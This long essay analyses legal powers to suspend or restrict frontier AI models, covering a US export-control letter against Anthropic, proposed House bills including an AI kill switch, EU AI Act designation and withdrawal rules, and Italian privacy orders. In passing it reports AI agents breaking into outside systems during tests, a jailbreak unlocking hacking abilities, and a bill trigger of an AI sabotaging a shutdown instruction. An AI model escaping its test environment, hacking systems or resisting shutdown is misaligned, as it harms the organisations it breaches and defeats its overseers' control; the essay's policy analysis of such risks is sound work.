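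A developer could apply this test to its own model before releasing it. The exclusions reflected the sensible idea that there is little point in controlling something foreign users can get elsewhere. Anthropic later raised the same point against the June order. But the test was crude, because the amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and the test ignored how well a developer's safeguards worked.

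In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation and saddled companies with burdensome new regulatory requirements" (quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026). Thirteen months later, Commerce had no general category for classifying Fable 5, so it wrote to one company instead. Just Security suggests that unless the government accepts broader safety rules, it may be able to act only through private directives like this one.

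The old rule controlled model weights, so it would have given Commerce a firmer basis for stopping Anthropic from sending copies of a model abroad, but not for stopping foreigners from asking the model questions.

### The major questions doctrine and the tariff case

Critics of the June order can also cite the major questions doctrine, under which American courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency uses a power of great economic and political significance. In 2021 the Supreme Court blocked a national eviction ban that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had imposed during the pandemic. The agency relied on a 1944 law that let it prevent the spread of disease through measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. The Court doubted that Congress had meant that law to let the agency regulate landlords and tenants.

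The Court first named the major questions doctrine in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case about power plants. It looked at the size of the claimed power, whether the agency had found it in an old and little-used provision, and whether Congress had considered the same idea without adopting it. The June order has some of these features. Commerce had never used this part of ECRA against a commercial AI model, the order affected customers around the world, and Congress was still considering a bill on remote access.

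*Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) gives this argument partial support. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the IEEPA tariffs, but only three justices in the majority, Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. In dissent, Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

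A lawyer challenging an order like Lutnick's should therefore probably put the plain meaning of "export" and "release" first, because all six justices in the tariff case majority held the government to the ordinary meaning of its statute. The major questions doctrine would be a useful second argument, but it is unclear how many justices would accept it. The facts are also less favourable to a challenger than those of the tariff case. Tariffs affected most of the economy, while the June order named two models from one company and lasted 18 days. ECRA plainly authorizes controls on exports, whereas IEEPA does not mention tariffs or duties among the powers it grants.

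IEEPA would not have been a better basis for the order. The tariff ruling left intact the President's power to block certain foreign transactions, and the Treasury's sanctions against Russia already cover some cloud-based services. But Congress has exempted "informational materials" from IEEPA controls, and Anthropic's customer Legion LegalTech argues in litigation that Fable 5 and its answers fall within that exemption. A 2019 executive order on communications technology is another possible basis, but it was aimed at foreign products entering the United States. Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

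### The argument that export law is broad by design

Many export lawyers would find the June order less surprising. Loveless (2026, *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*) points out that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a model with both civilian and military uses is the kind of product they exist to govern. If officials believe that a jailbreak could give foreigners access to dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop the export at once and settle the technical merits later. A detailed statute for AI models might only slow officials down.

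Commerce has often used private letters to require licences for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and has followed some of them with public rules. These letters can be seen as a stopgap between discovering a risk and writing a regulation. Congress also appears to have accepted the department's practice of defining some disclosures inside the United States as exports. The department could therefore try to amend its regulations to cover remote access to models, although a court would still have to decide whether ECRA allows that.

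There are also practical reasons to doubt that a challenge would succeed. Forecast International's analyst, Vincent Carchidi, recalled that commentators had confidently predicted in March that the courts would quickly reject the supply chain designation. It was still in force in June, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it in September. Carchidi also thought that Amodei's essay might hamper a lawsuit, because the government had acted on one of the four risks it listed and on a warning from an outside researcher. But Amodei had asked for a third-party assessment within a fair process, which is more than a warning from one company's security team.

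The case for speed is strongest in the first few days. If a model can help someone break into a hospital network, officials shouldn't have to wait for a hearing before they act. But a hearing has to follow at some point. Lutnick's letter had no end date and remained in effect until Commerce revised or withdrew it, and ECRA exempts most such decisions from ordinary court review. The chip letters concerned sales to particular foreign buyers, who could expect to need permission from Washington, whereas Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

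The White House also disclaimed mandatory licensing when it chose its voluntary process on June 2, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. The executive order gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and decide which models should count as "covered". Forecast International thought those tests were almost certainly unfinished when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, which would mean the administration acted on the danger before deciding how to measure it. That weakens the claim that the export system was working as its designers intended, though it does not make the letter unlawful.

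### What the state laws allow

The main state laws on frontier models rely on disclosure and do not include a power to stop a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and notify the state of serious safety incidents. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including when a developer breaks its own published plan, but the law gives no official the power to withdraw the model.

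New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul secured amendments that replaced this prohibition with an approach closer to California's, centred on published safety plans and incident reports.

Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as a target of a proposed federal ban on state rules about transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. None of those rules includes a power to suspend a model. A state attorney general could still ask a court to stop a particular product under general consumer protection law, but would have to prove an ordinary violation, such as deceiving customers.

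### The proposals in Congress

Two U.S. House bills from July 2026 would expressly authorize federal officials to stop a model. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bills differ mainly on whether officials may act on a predicted danger or must wait for something to go wrong.

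| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Which models | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing to develop and earn their operator at least $500 million a year |
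| Trigger | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A "covered incident" that has already happened, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down |
| Duration | 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days for a final order, renewable after a new finding | No fixed limit |
| Developer's chance to respond | Notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent; a hearing on request | A request for reconsideration within 48 hours, which the Secretary must decide within five days |
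| Maximum penalty for defying an order | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

The FRONTIER Act would address most of the complaints about the June letter. Before issuing a final order, the Secretary would have to apply any methods the department had published for assessing the danger, and would have to put the facts and reasons for the order in writing. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to rescind it once those conditions were met or the danger had passed. At the hearing, the government would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

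Lutnick would probably have struggled to meet this bill's test in June. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Help with a cyber weapon counts only if that help is not otherwise publicly available, and Anthropic's tests suggested that other models could reproduce the reported exploit. If Lutnick had evidence of a greater danger, the bill would have let him issue a provisional order the same day. He could also have limited the order to versions of the model without particular safeguards, which is close to how the dispute ended.

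The Kill Switch Act would not have helped him, because an Amazon researcher's discovery of a jailbreak is not a covered incident. The bill might also fail to cover more serious events. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, while the bill excludes structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The draft is dated July 13, before the disclosure, so its sponsors may not have had such an event in mind.

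Other proposals go further. Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill under which Congress itself would prohibit the release of "superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). A ban written into the statute would avoid most questions about an official's authority, though courts could still review it under the Constitution.

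None of these proposals had become law by late November. Lieu hoped to pass his bill before the new Congress met in January, when Democrats would control both chambers. On November 19, Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that would preserve state laws offering more protection. She had not yet published the text, and it was unclear whether Obernolte would support the change.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced might not prevent another letter like Lutnick's. The bill would make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and restrictions imposed on that ground outside the procedure would be unenforceable. But Lutnick's stated ground was diversion to foreign military intelligence. A future secretary could issue the same letter under ECRA and say that catastrophic risk was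 not a substantial reason for it, and a developer would have to persuade a judge that it was.

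## The European Union's criteria for designating and restricting models

The European Union (EU) already has the kind of statute that critics of the June letter want from Congress. The AI Act, passed in 2024, defines which models need special supervision and lists what officials can do about them, up to taking a model off the European market. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. The Commission gained its powers over developers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, about seven weeks after Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

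A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. All companies that supply one in the EU, which the Act calls providers, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of a model with "systemic risk" must also test it, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks.

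The EU designates a model by placing it in the systemic-risk class. Customers can still use the model, whereas the American designation of Anthropic itself excluded the company. The EU's AI Act does not cover AI that a government uses only for military or national security purposes, so it would not have applied to Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War.

The Act regulates "making available on the market", which means supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a business, whether or not users pay. This includes a model on a server in California if the company offers it to people in the EU, so the Act avoids the American argument over whether using a hosted model is an "export".

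### The definition and the computing threshold

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through products built on the models, according to *Article 93 Power to request measures* in Springlex's online edition of EU law. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the set of models that qualify changes as the technology improves.

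Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This is a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act and the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule.

A computing threshold has the advantage that a provider can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. Recital 111, part of the Act's introductory text, says the threshold should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve and supplemented with tests of what models can do. The Commission can make these changes without a new act of the European Parliament.

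Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a model is, as a rule of thumb, general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained only to transcribe speech does not qualify, however much computation it used. Computation used to generate synthetic training data counts toward the systemic-risk threshold, along with the main training run. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. The guidelines are not legally binding, but they may limit how the Commission can treat a provider that relied on them.

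Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the test for high-impact capabilities, or after the provider learns that it will. The provider can argue at the same time that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Once the model passes the threshold, the provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission can reject arguments that are not "sufficiently substantiated". For example, a company that used 2 × 10²⁵ operations on a training run that went badly could submit test results showing that its model performs far below the leading ones, but it would have to persuade the Commission.

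### Designating a model below the threshold

Below 10²⁵ operations there is no presumption, and the Commission has to justify a designation under Annex XIII of the Act. The annex tells it to take account of:

- the number of parameters, or weights;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computing used in training, or substitutes for that figure such as cost, time or energy;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences;
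- its results in capability tests, including how autonomous it is, how well it learns new tasks and what tools it can use;
- its impact on the EU market through its reach, which the law presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it;
- the number of registered end users.

Suppose a small European company trains a model with 4 × 10²⁴ operations. In tests, the model finds and exploits software vulnerabilities almost as well as the largest models, and 12,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use it. The Commission might act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, which Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes as a group of 60 independent experts. The Commission could then ask the company for its documentation and test results.

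Even under the computing threshold, the company would have to notify the Commission if its model matched the best ones, because the duty to notify depends on capabilities, and the computing figure only creates a presumption about them. Since this model falls slightly short of the best, the Commission would rely on equivalence to designate it. The low computing figure would count against designation, while the hacking results and the number of business users would count in favour. The annex assigns no weights, so the Commission could designate the model if it explained why hacking ability mattered more than the modest amount of computing.

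The case would be harder if the model had the same 12,000 business users but only helped them sort invoices. Article 51 refers to "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so the Commission could argue that reach is enough. But the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, and an invoice-sorting model has no such capabilities. The company seems to have the better argument, although Recital 111 mentions reach as a separate ground, which gives the Commission some support.

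After designation, the company would have to meet the extra duties, and its model would go on a public list. It could ask for a reassessment after six months if it had new, objective and detailed reasons. Article 52 offers this reassessment only for models that the Commission has designated under Annex XIII, not for those that entered the class by passing the threshold, even if newer models have since overtaken them.

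The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the threshold yet. Its best-known designation of an AI service came under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. On August 31, 2026, it classified ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" because it had passed 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). A user count is much harder to dispute than the seven factors of Annex XIII, though the Commission still had to decide whether ChatGPT was a search engine.

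### From questions to withdrawal

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models become more intrusive in stages, and each has its own condition.

| Provision | What the Commission can do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request documents and information | The information is necessary to assess compliance |
| Article 92 | Test the model, with access to it | The information already gathered is insufficient to assess compliance, or the Commission is investigating the systemic risks of a model in that class |
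| Article 93(1)(a) | Request steps to comply with the basic duties on documentation, copyright and EU representation | "Necessary and appropriate" |
| Article 93(1)(b) | Request measures to reduce a risk | "Necessary and appropriate", and an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level |
| Article 93(1)(c) | Restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it | "Necessary and appropriate" |

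The AI Office consults a board of representatives from the member states before evaluating a model under Article 92. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, issued in July 2026, sets out the details. Evaluators can ask for the model's weights and the same access as the provider's employees, and can make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what they tested.

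As the table shows, Article 93 requires an evaluation and a serious concern before the Commission asks a provider to reduce a risk. Read literally, it attaches neither condition to withdrawing the model altogether, so the harshest measure oddly has the loosest test. Some press accounts omit this difference. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article based on reporting by Politico, applies the "serious and substantiated" test to withdrawal as well.

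There are good reasons to read the condition more strictly than its wording suggests. Proportionality requires the Commission to choose the least onerous measure that will work, so it would normally have to explain why a filter or a limit on certain users was not enough. Recital 164, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), also describes all these measures, including withdrawal, as ways of enforcing the provider's obligations. A provider that had met every obligation could therefore argue that the Commission had nothing to enforce. The Commission would answer that a recital cannot add a condition that the article leaves out. No court has yet decided the point.

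A provider that ignores a "request" under Article 93 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Anthropic's four commitments of June 30 were not binding in this way, whereas a decision under Article 93 would identify the commitments a provider had to keep.

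A provider can switch off access to a model it hosts, but it may be unable to recall one whose weights it has published, because users can keep running their own copies. Publishing the weights does not exempt a systemic-risk model from the Act, so the Commission could order a recall that the provider cannot carry out.

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in an earlier EU regulation on product safety checks. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure, tell the provider about it without delay and explain how to challenge it. Before acting, it must give the provider at least ten working days to respond, unless urgency makes that impossible. In urgent cases, it must hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. Before a fine, separate rules give the provider at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and access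 to the documents cited in them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

So far, the Commission has mainly requested information. In late August it sent questions about safety and security to more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, but did not publicly name them, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48 (2026). A company's duties for a model depend partly on when it released the model, because the Act gives companies more time to comply for models already on the market in August 2025.

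In October the AI Office sent further requests for information to OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach and to Anthropic, which had disclosed that Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during tests. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reported that the Commission had found the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient. In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

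Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the investigation as the Act's first enforcement test. The investigation has already exposed a problem with the Act's scope. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, so some lawyers conclude that it does not cover models still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

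The official's theory is weak if it treats a hacking incident as placing a model on the market, because nobody has supplied an escaped agent to a customer. The Commission has a better argument under the Act's rules on systemic risk, which require providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that risk assessment failed during internal research. The exemption would also be harder to invoke for any model already on sale in Europe when the test took place. Even if the Commission wins, withdrawal would achieve little against a model that is not on the market.

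### The Italian orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

European officials had already used a privacy law to take an AI service offline. On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, invoked the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to order OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a software bug had exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles and payment details. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. It also criticised ChatGPT's inaccurate statements about people and the lack of any check on users' ages.

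The GDPR lets a data protection authority ban the processing of personal data but gives it no power specifically over AI models. ChatGPT cannot answer a question without processing what the user types, so when Italy's authority, the Garante, imposed such a ban, OpenAI blocked access from the country. In April the Garante listed the changes it wanted, and OpenAI restored the service on April 28 after adding clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check.

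The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and reportedly annulled it a year later. Those rulings concerned the fine, so they do not settle whether the Garante could lawfully halt the service on an urgent basis in 2023.

On January 30, 2025, the Garante ordered the two companies behind the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. It had asked them what data they collected and where they stored it, and they had replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. DeepSeek does not appear to have agreed terms for lifting the order or to have obtained a court ruling on it.

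Italy's competition authority had more success than the Garante. It complained that DeepSeek gave users too little warning that its answers could be false, and none in Italian. According to Mondaq's *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the authority closed the case in December 2025 after the companies promised a permanent Italian banner and work on reducing errors. The companies had told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy.

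In 2023 the GDPR had the effect of a ban on ChatGPT in Italy, much as export control law had the effect of a ban in June 2026. The Italian measure fitted its statute better than the export control measure did, because each change demanded by the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, answered a complaint about personal data or children. The Garante could not have used the GDPR to keep ChatGPT offline on the grounds that the model was good at hacking. National authorities have since lost some of their freedom to act alone. OpenAI had no EU headquarters in 2023 but has since opened one in Ireland, whose regulator now normally leads on cross-border cases. Under the AI Act, only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, although the GDPR still applies to the services built on them.

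### Whether the criteria are too loose

Critics can point to the "necessary and appropriate" test for withdrawal and to the unweighted list in Annex XIII. An official determined to designate a model could probably find a supporting factor in the list, but would also have to address the other factors. EU law requires the Commission to examine the relevant evidence carefully and give reasons. A decision that only repeated the statute's words, as Hegseth's finding on alternatives did, would be vulnerable in the EU courts, even though judges give officials latitude on technical questions.

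In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the criteria leave too much to the companies. Providers partly define compliance and frontier safety for themselves. They choose what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would expose the choices without dictating them.

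Her complaint is persuasive because the main guide to compliance is a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with industry, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, but Meta refused. If a provider has followed the code and its own published methods, the Commission will find it harder to show a breach. But the Commission can run its own tests, and Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

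### Whether the procedure is too slow

The ordinary route to a risk-reduction measure takes time because the Commission has to consult the board, obtain access to the model, test it, form a serious concern and normally hear the provider. Lutnick's letter, by contrast, took effect as soon as Anthropic received it.

The Commission answered this criticism in its July regulation, which entered into force on August 10. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before opening formal proceedings. It needs only a *prima facie* finding, meaning that the evidence points at first sight to a breach of the Act by the provider.

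If the Amazon report on Fable 5 had reached Brussels after that date, the Commission's options would have depended on how it assessed the technique. If it believed that the technique unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, it could have made a prima facie finding that Anthropic had failed to reduce a serious risk, and stopped European access within days. If it accepted Anthropic's account of a few known vulnerabilities that weaker models could also find, it would have struggled to identify a breach. The Commission could not use the interim power against a dangerous model whose provider had done everything the Act required. It would then have to rely on Article 93, whose wording on withdrawal is disputed.

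The interim power may also be open to challenge. The AI Act does not expressly empower the Commission to order interim measures against general-purpose models, whereas the Digital Services Act does so for online platforms. The Commission created the interim power in a regulation on how to conduct evaluations and fining proceedings. A provider could argue that a procedural rule cannot add a power to ban, and could ask the EU courts to suspend the order while the case is pending. The Commission's best reply is that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and the regulation only settles how quickly it may act. But the regulation lets the Commission "order" a restriction, while the wording of Article 93 is "request".

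Staffing could delay the Commission more than the procedure does. According to Politico's reporting, relayed by tportal, the unit that supervises the most advanced models had 37 people and no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In the Hugging Face case, the Commission did not send OpenAI specific questions about a July attack until October, although its powers had begun in early August and the Act let it request information without an evaluation or hearing.

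## Whether published criteria bind the government that issued them

The European Commission must consider the factors in Annex XIII because they are part of the AI Act. It wrote the July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models itself, so it can rewrite them without a new law. Most criteria for AI models will probably be issued as guidance, because officials can revise guidance about as quickly as the technology changes. American, British and EU courts all require an agency to justify departing from its own guidance, but they disagree about how strong the justification must be.

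### Binding regulations in the United States

Lawyers call an American agency's duty to obey its own regulations the *Accardi* rule, after *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954). Joseph Accardi, who had entered the country illegally, asked the Justice Department to suspend his deportation. The Attorney General's regulations gave that decision to the Board of Immigration Appeals. But the Attorney General had circulated a confidential list of "unsavory characters" he wanted to deport, and Accardi was on it. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Attorney General could not dictate the Board's decision unless he first amended the regulations, which required the Board to use its own judgment.

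Accardi won only a hearing on whether the list had influenced the Board. Board members testified that they had made up their own minds, and in 1955 the Supreme Court ruled against him. The rule guarantees the procedure in the regulations, but a person who gets that procedure may still lose.

This rule underlies Judge Lin's finding that the wrong under secretary had assessed Anthropic. Government lawyers conceded the procedural errors, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. An agency has more freedom with rules that merely organise its own work. In *American Farm Lines v. Black Ball Freight Service* (1970), the Supreme Court let a transport regulator overlook gaps in a trucking company's application, because the filing rules existed to inform the regulator and the company's competitors had not shown substantial harm. A future government would probably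 struggle to make the same argument about who writes a risk assessment, because keeping the assessment away from the contract negotiator also protects the supplier.

### How an American agency can leave its guidance

An agency may depart from a policy that is not a binding regulation, but it has to do so openly. The Supreme Court set out the test in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). For many years the Federal Communications Commission did not punish broadcasters for a single swear word. It abandoned that policy in 2004, and then ruled that Fox had broken the indecency rules by airing swearing on live award shows in 2002 and 2003. The Court upheld the change by five votes to four. The Commission had to show that it knew it was changing course and had good reasons, but it did not have to prove that the new policy was better than the old one. The Court expected a fuller explanation if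 the new policy contradicted the agency's earlier factual findings or if people had relied heavily on the old one.

In 2012 the Court set aside the rulings against Fox because the broadcasts came before the Commission announced its stricter policy, and due process requires fair notice of what the law forbids. An AI developer could use that decision to fight a fine for releasing a model that met the published test at the time. The decision would help much less against a suspension, which stops future use rather than punishing past conduct.

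*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) concerned a 2012 memorandum that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. The department ended the programme in 2017. Five justices found the decision arbitrary, partly because the acting secretary had not considered how people had relied on the programme when they enrolled in degrees, started careers and bought homes. The government pointed out that the memorandum expressly gave nobody any rights. The Court replied that such a disclaimer affects how strong the reliance is, but the agency must still consider that reliance. This matters for AI guidance because it will nearly always carry a similar disclaimer.

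The latest major decision on the test is the U.S. Supreme Court's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025). Under a 2009 law, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new tobacco product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health" before selling it. For years, FDA officials described in guidance and at public meetings what a good application would contain. Two makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids then applied, and the agency refused them along with hundreds of other companies. It said they had no randomised trial, long-term study or similarly reliable evidence that their sweet flavours benefited smokers more than tobacco flavour did.

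An appeals court held that the FDA had surprised the applicants by changing its requirements. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed on most points. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that it was "hard to find in all this verbiage any specific commitments" about the studies an applicant needed. FDA officials had commented on the strength of different kinds of evidence but had never set a clear test that the agency could later abandon.

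The applicants, whose products were not cartridge devices, also relied on 2020 guidance in which the FDA prioritized enforcement against cartridge devices. The U.S. Supreme Court found no "safe harbor" for other devices, since the FDA had also prioritized products whose marketing was likely to attract minors. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) quotes Justice Alito's statement that a company's belief about how an agency will probably use its enforcement discretion is not a serious reliance interest.

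The FDA told companies that their marketing plans, which set out how they would keep their products away from young people, were critical. It then decided not to evaluate the plans "for the sake of efficiency". In the Supreme Court, the FDA did not dispute that this was an error, but argued that it was harmless because the agency had rejected other companies with materially identical plans. The justices sent that question back to the appeal court.

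Alito wrote in a footnote to the opinion that the Court had traditionally applied the test to positions an agency took in a more formal setting. Neither side disputed that the test also covers non-binding guidance, so the Court assumed this without deciding it. He distinguished *Regents* because the 2012 memorandum in that case had set up a standardised review process that resembled adjudication. A lawyer defending a suspension could therefore argue that an agency doesn't have to explain why it departed from a policy paper on its website. That argument is far from certain to succeed, because the Court said in 2015 that agencies must explain changes to interpretive rules, which are a common kind of guidance.

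The decision also makes vague guidance safer for an agency than precise guidance, because officials who publish a clear test may have to justify departing from it. The Regulatory Review's *Nothing to See Here, Move Along* (2025) criticises agencies that make policy case by case, because companies then have to infer the rules from what they can learn about individual decisions. An AI regulator that wanted to avoid lawsuits could wrongly conclude that it should publish as little as possible.

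The Court has also applied the test to an agency that abandoned a long-standing enforcement practice, so a position can count even if it does not appear in a guidance document. In June 2025, while Anthropic's usage restrictions were in place, the General Services Administration and the Department of War gave Claude the highest cloud security authorisations for unclassified information. In March 2026, Hegseth called the company a supply chain risk. Approving one product is a weaker commitment than publishing a rule for all products, but a supplier in Anthropic's position could fairly ask what had changed about the product.

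### MetLife and the Financial Stability Oversight Council

The closest precedent for a designation that ignored published guidance involves an insurance company. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal regulators led by the Treasury Secretary. The council may designate a nonbank financial company for supervision by the Federal Reserve under stricter rules if "material financial distress" at the company could threaten the country's financial stability. The statute lists ten factors for the council to consider, including the company's debts and its links with other large firms, plus any other "risk-related factors" the council considers appropriate. Like Annex XIII, the statute assigns no weights to these factors.

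In 2012, after taking public comments, the council published guidance that sorted these factors into six categories. It would use a company's size, its connections and the difficulty of replacing its services to judge how much damage the company's distress would do. It would use the company's borrowing, its exposure to a sudden shortage of cash and how much it was already regulated to judge how vulnerable the company was to distress. The council also said it would find a threat only if the disruption to finance would be "sufficiently severe to inflict significant damage on the broader economy".

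The council told MetLife in July 2013 that it was under consideration. Over the next 14 months, its staff met the company 12 times and received more than 21,000 pages of material. It held a hearing in November 2014 and voted 9–1 for designation in December. Although this process was far more careful than the one Anthropic received, Collyer (2016) rescinded the designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* because the council had twice departed from its guidance without admitting it and had refused to consider cost.

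The first departure was in how the council assessed vulnerability. It had used all six categories to judge the effects of distress at MetLife, but none to judge how likely that distress was. The council argued that it had never promised to estimate a likelihood, and that the same weaknesses that expose a company to distress also spread it to others. Collyer pointed out that the guidance called companies with heavy debts and little supervision "more likely to be more vulnerable". The council's lawyer insisted that its position had been "consistent all the way along", and argued only at the hearing, as a fallback, that the council had explained any change. Collyer rejected the fallback because an agency that denies changing its policy cannot have given good reasons for the change.

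The council had also abandoned its definition of a threat. It added up the amounts that other firms had at stake in MetLife and refused to subtract $48.7 billion in collateral. It noted, for example, that holders of $30.6 billion of one type of MetLife security "could sustain losses", but did not estimate how much they would lose or how that would harm the economy. Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". An AI regulator could easily repeat this mistake by counting the hospitals and banks that use a model without estimating how an attacker would harm any of them.

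The council said the statute did not require it to weigh what designation would cost MetLife. Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that an agency with power to regulate power plants where "appropriate and necessary" could not treat cost as irrelevant. She reasoned that billions of dollars in new expenses could push MetLife closer to the distress the council feared, so cost was a "risk-related" factor too. This is the most debatable part of her ruling, because Congress wrote "risk-related" into the financial statute but not into the law on power plants. Her reading relied partly on the council's own guidance on vulnerability, so the council would also have had a stronger position on cost if it had openly dropped that part of the guidance.

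The government appealed, and MetLife filed its *Brief for Appellee* (2016) that August. The D.C. Circuit heard argument in October but never ruled on the designation, because the two sides agreed to drop the appeal in January 2018, after the Trump administration took office. The court overturned Collyer in 2017 only on a separate dispute about sealed court papers. Collyer's ruling on the designation therefore stands, but it doesn't bind any other judge. By the end of 2018 the council had withdrawn its designations of the other companies.

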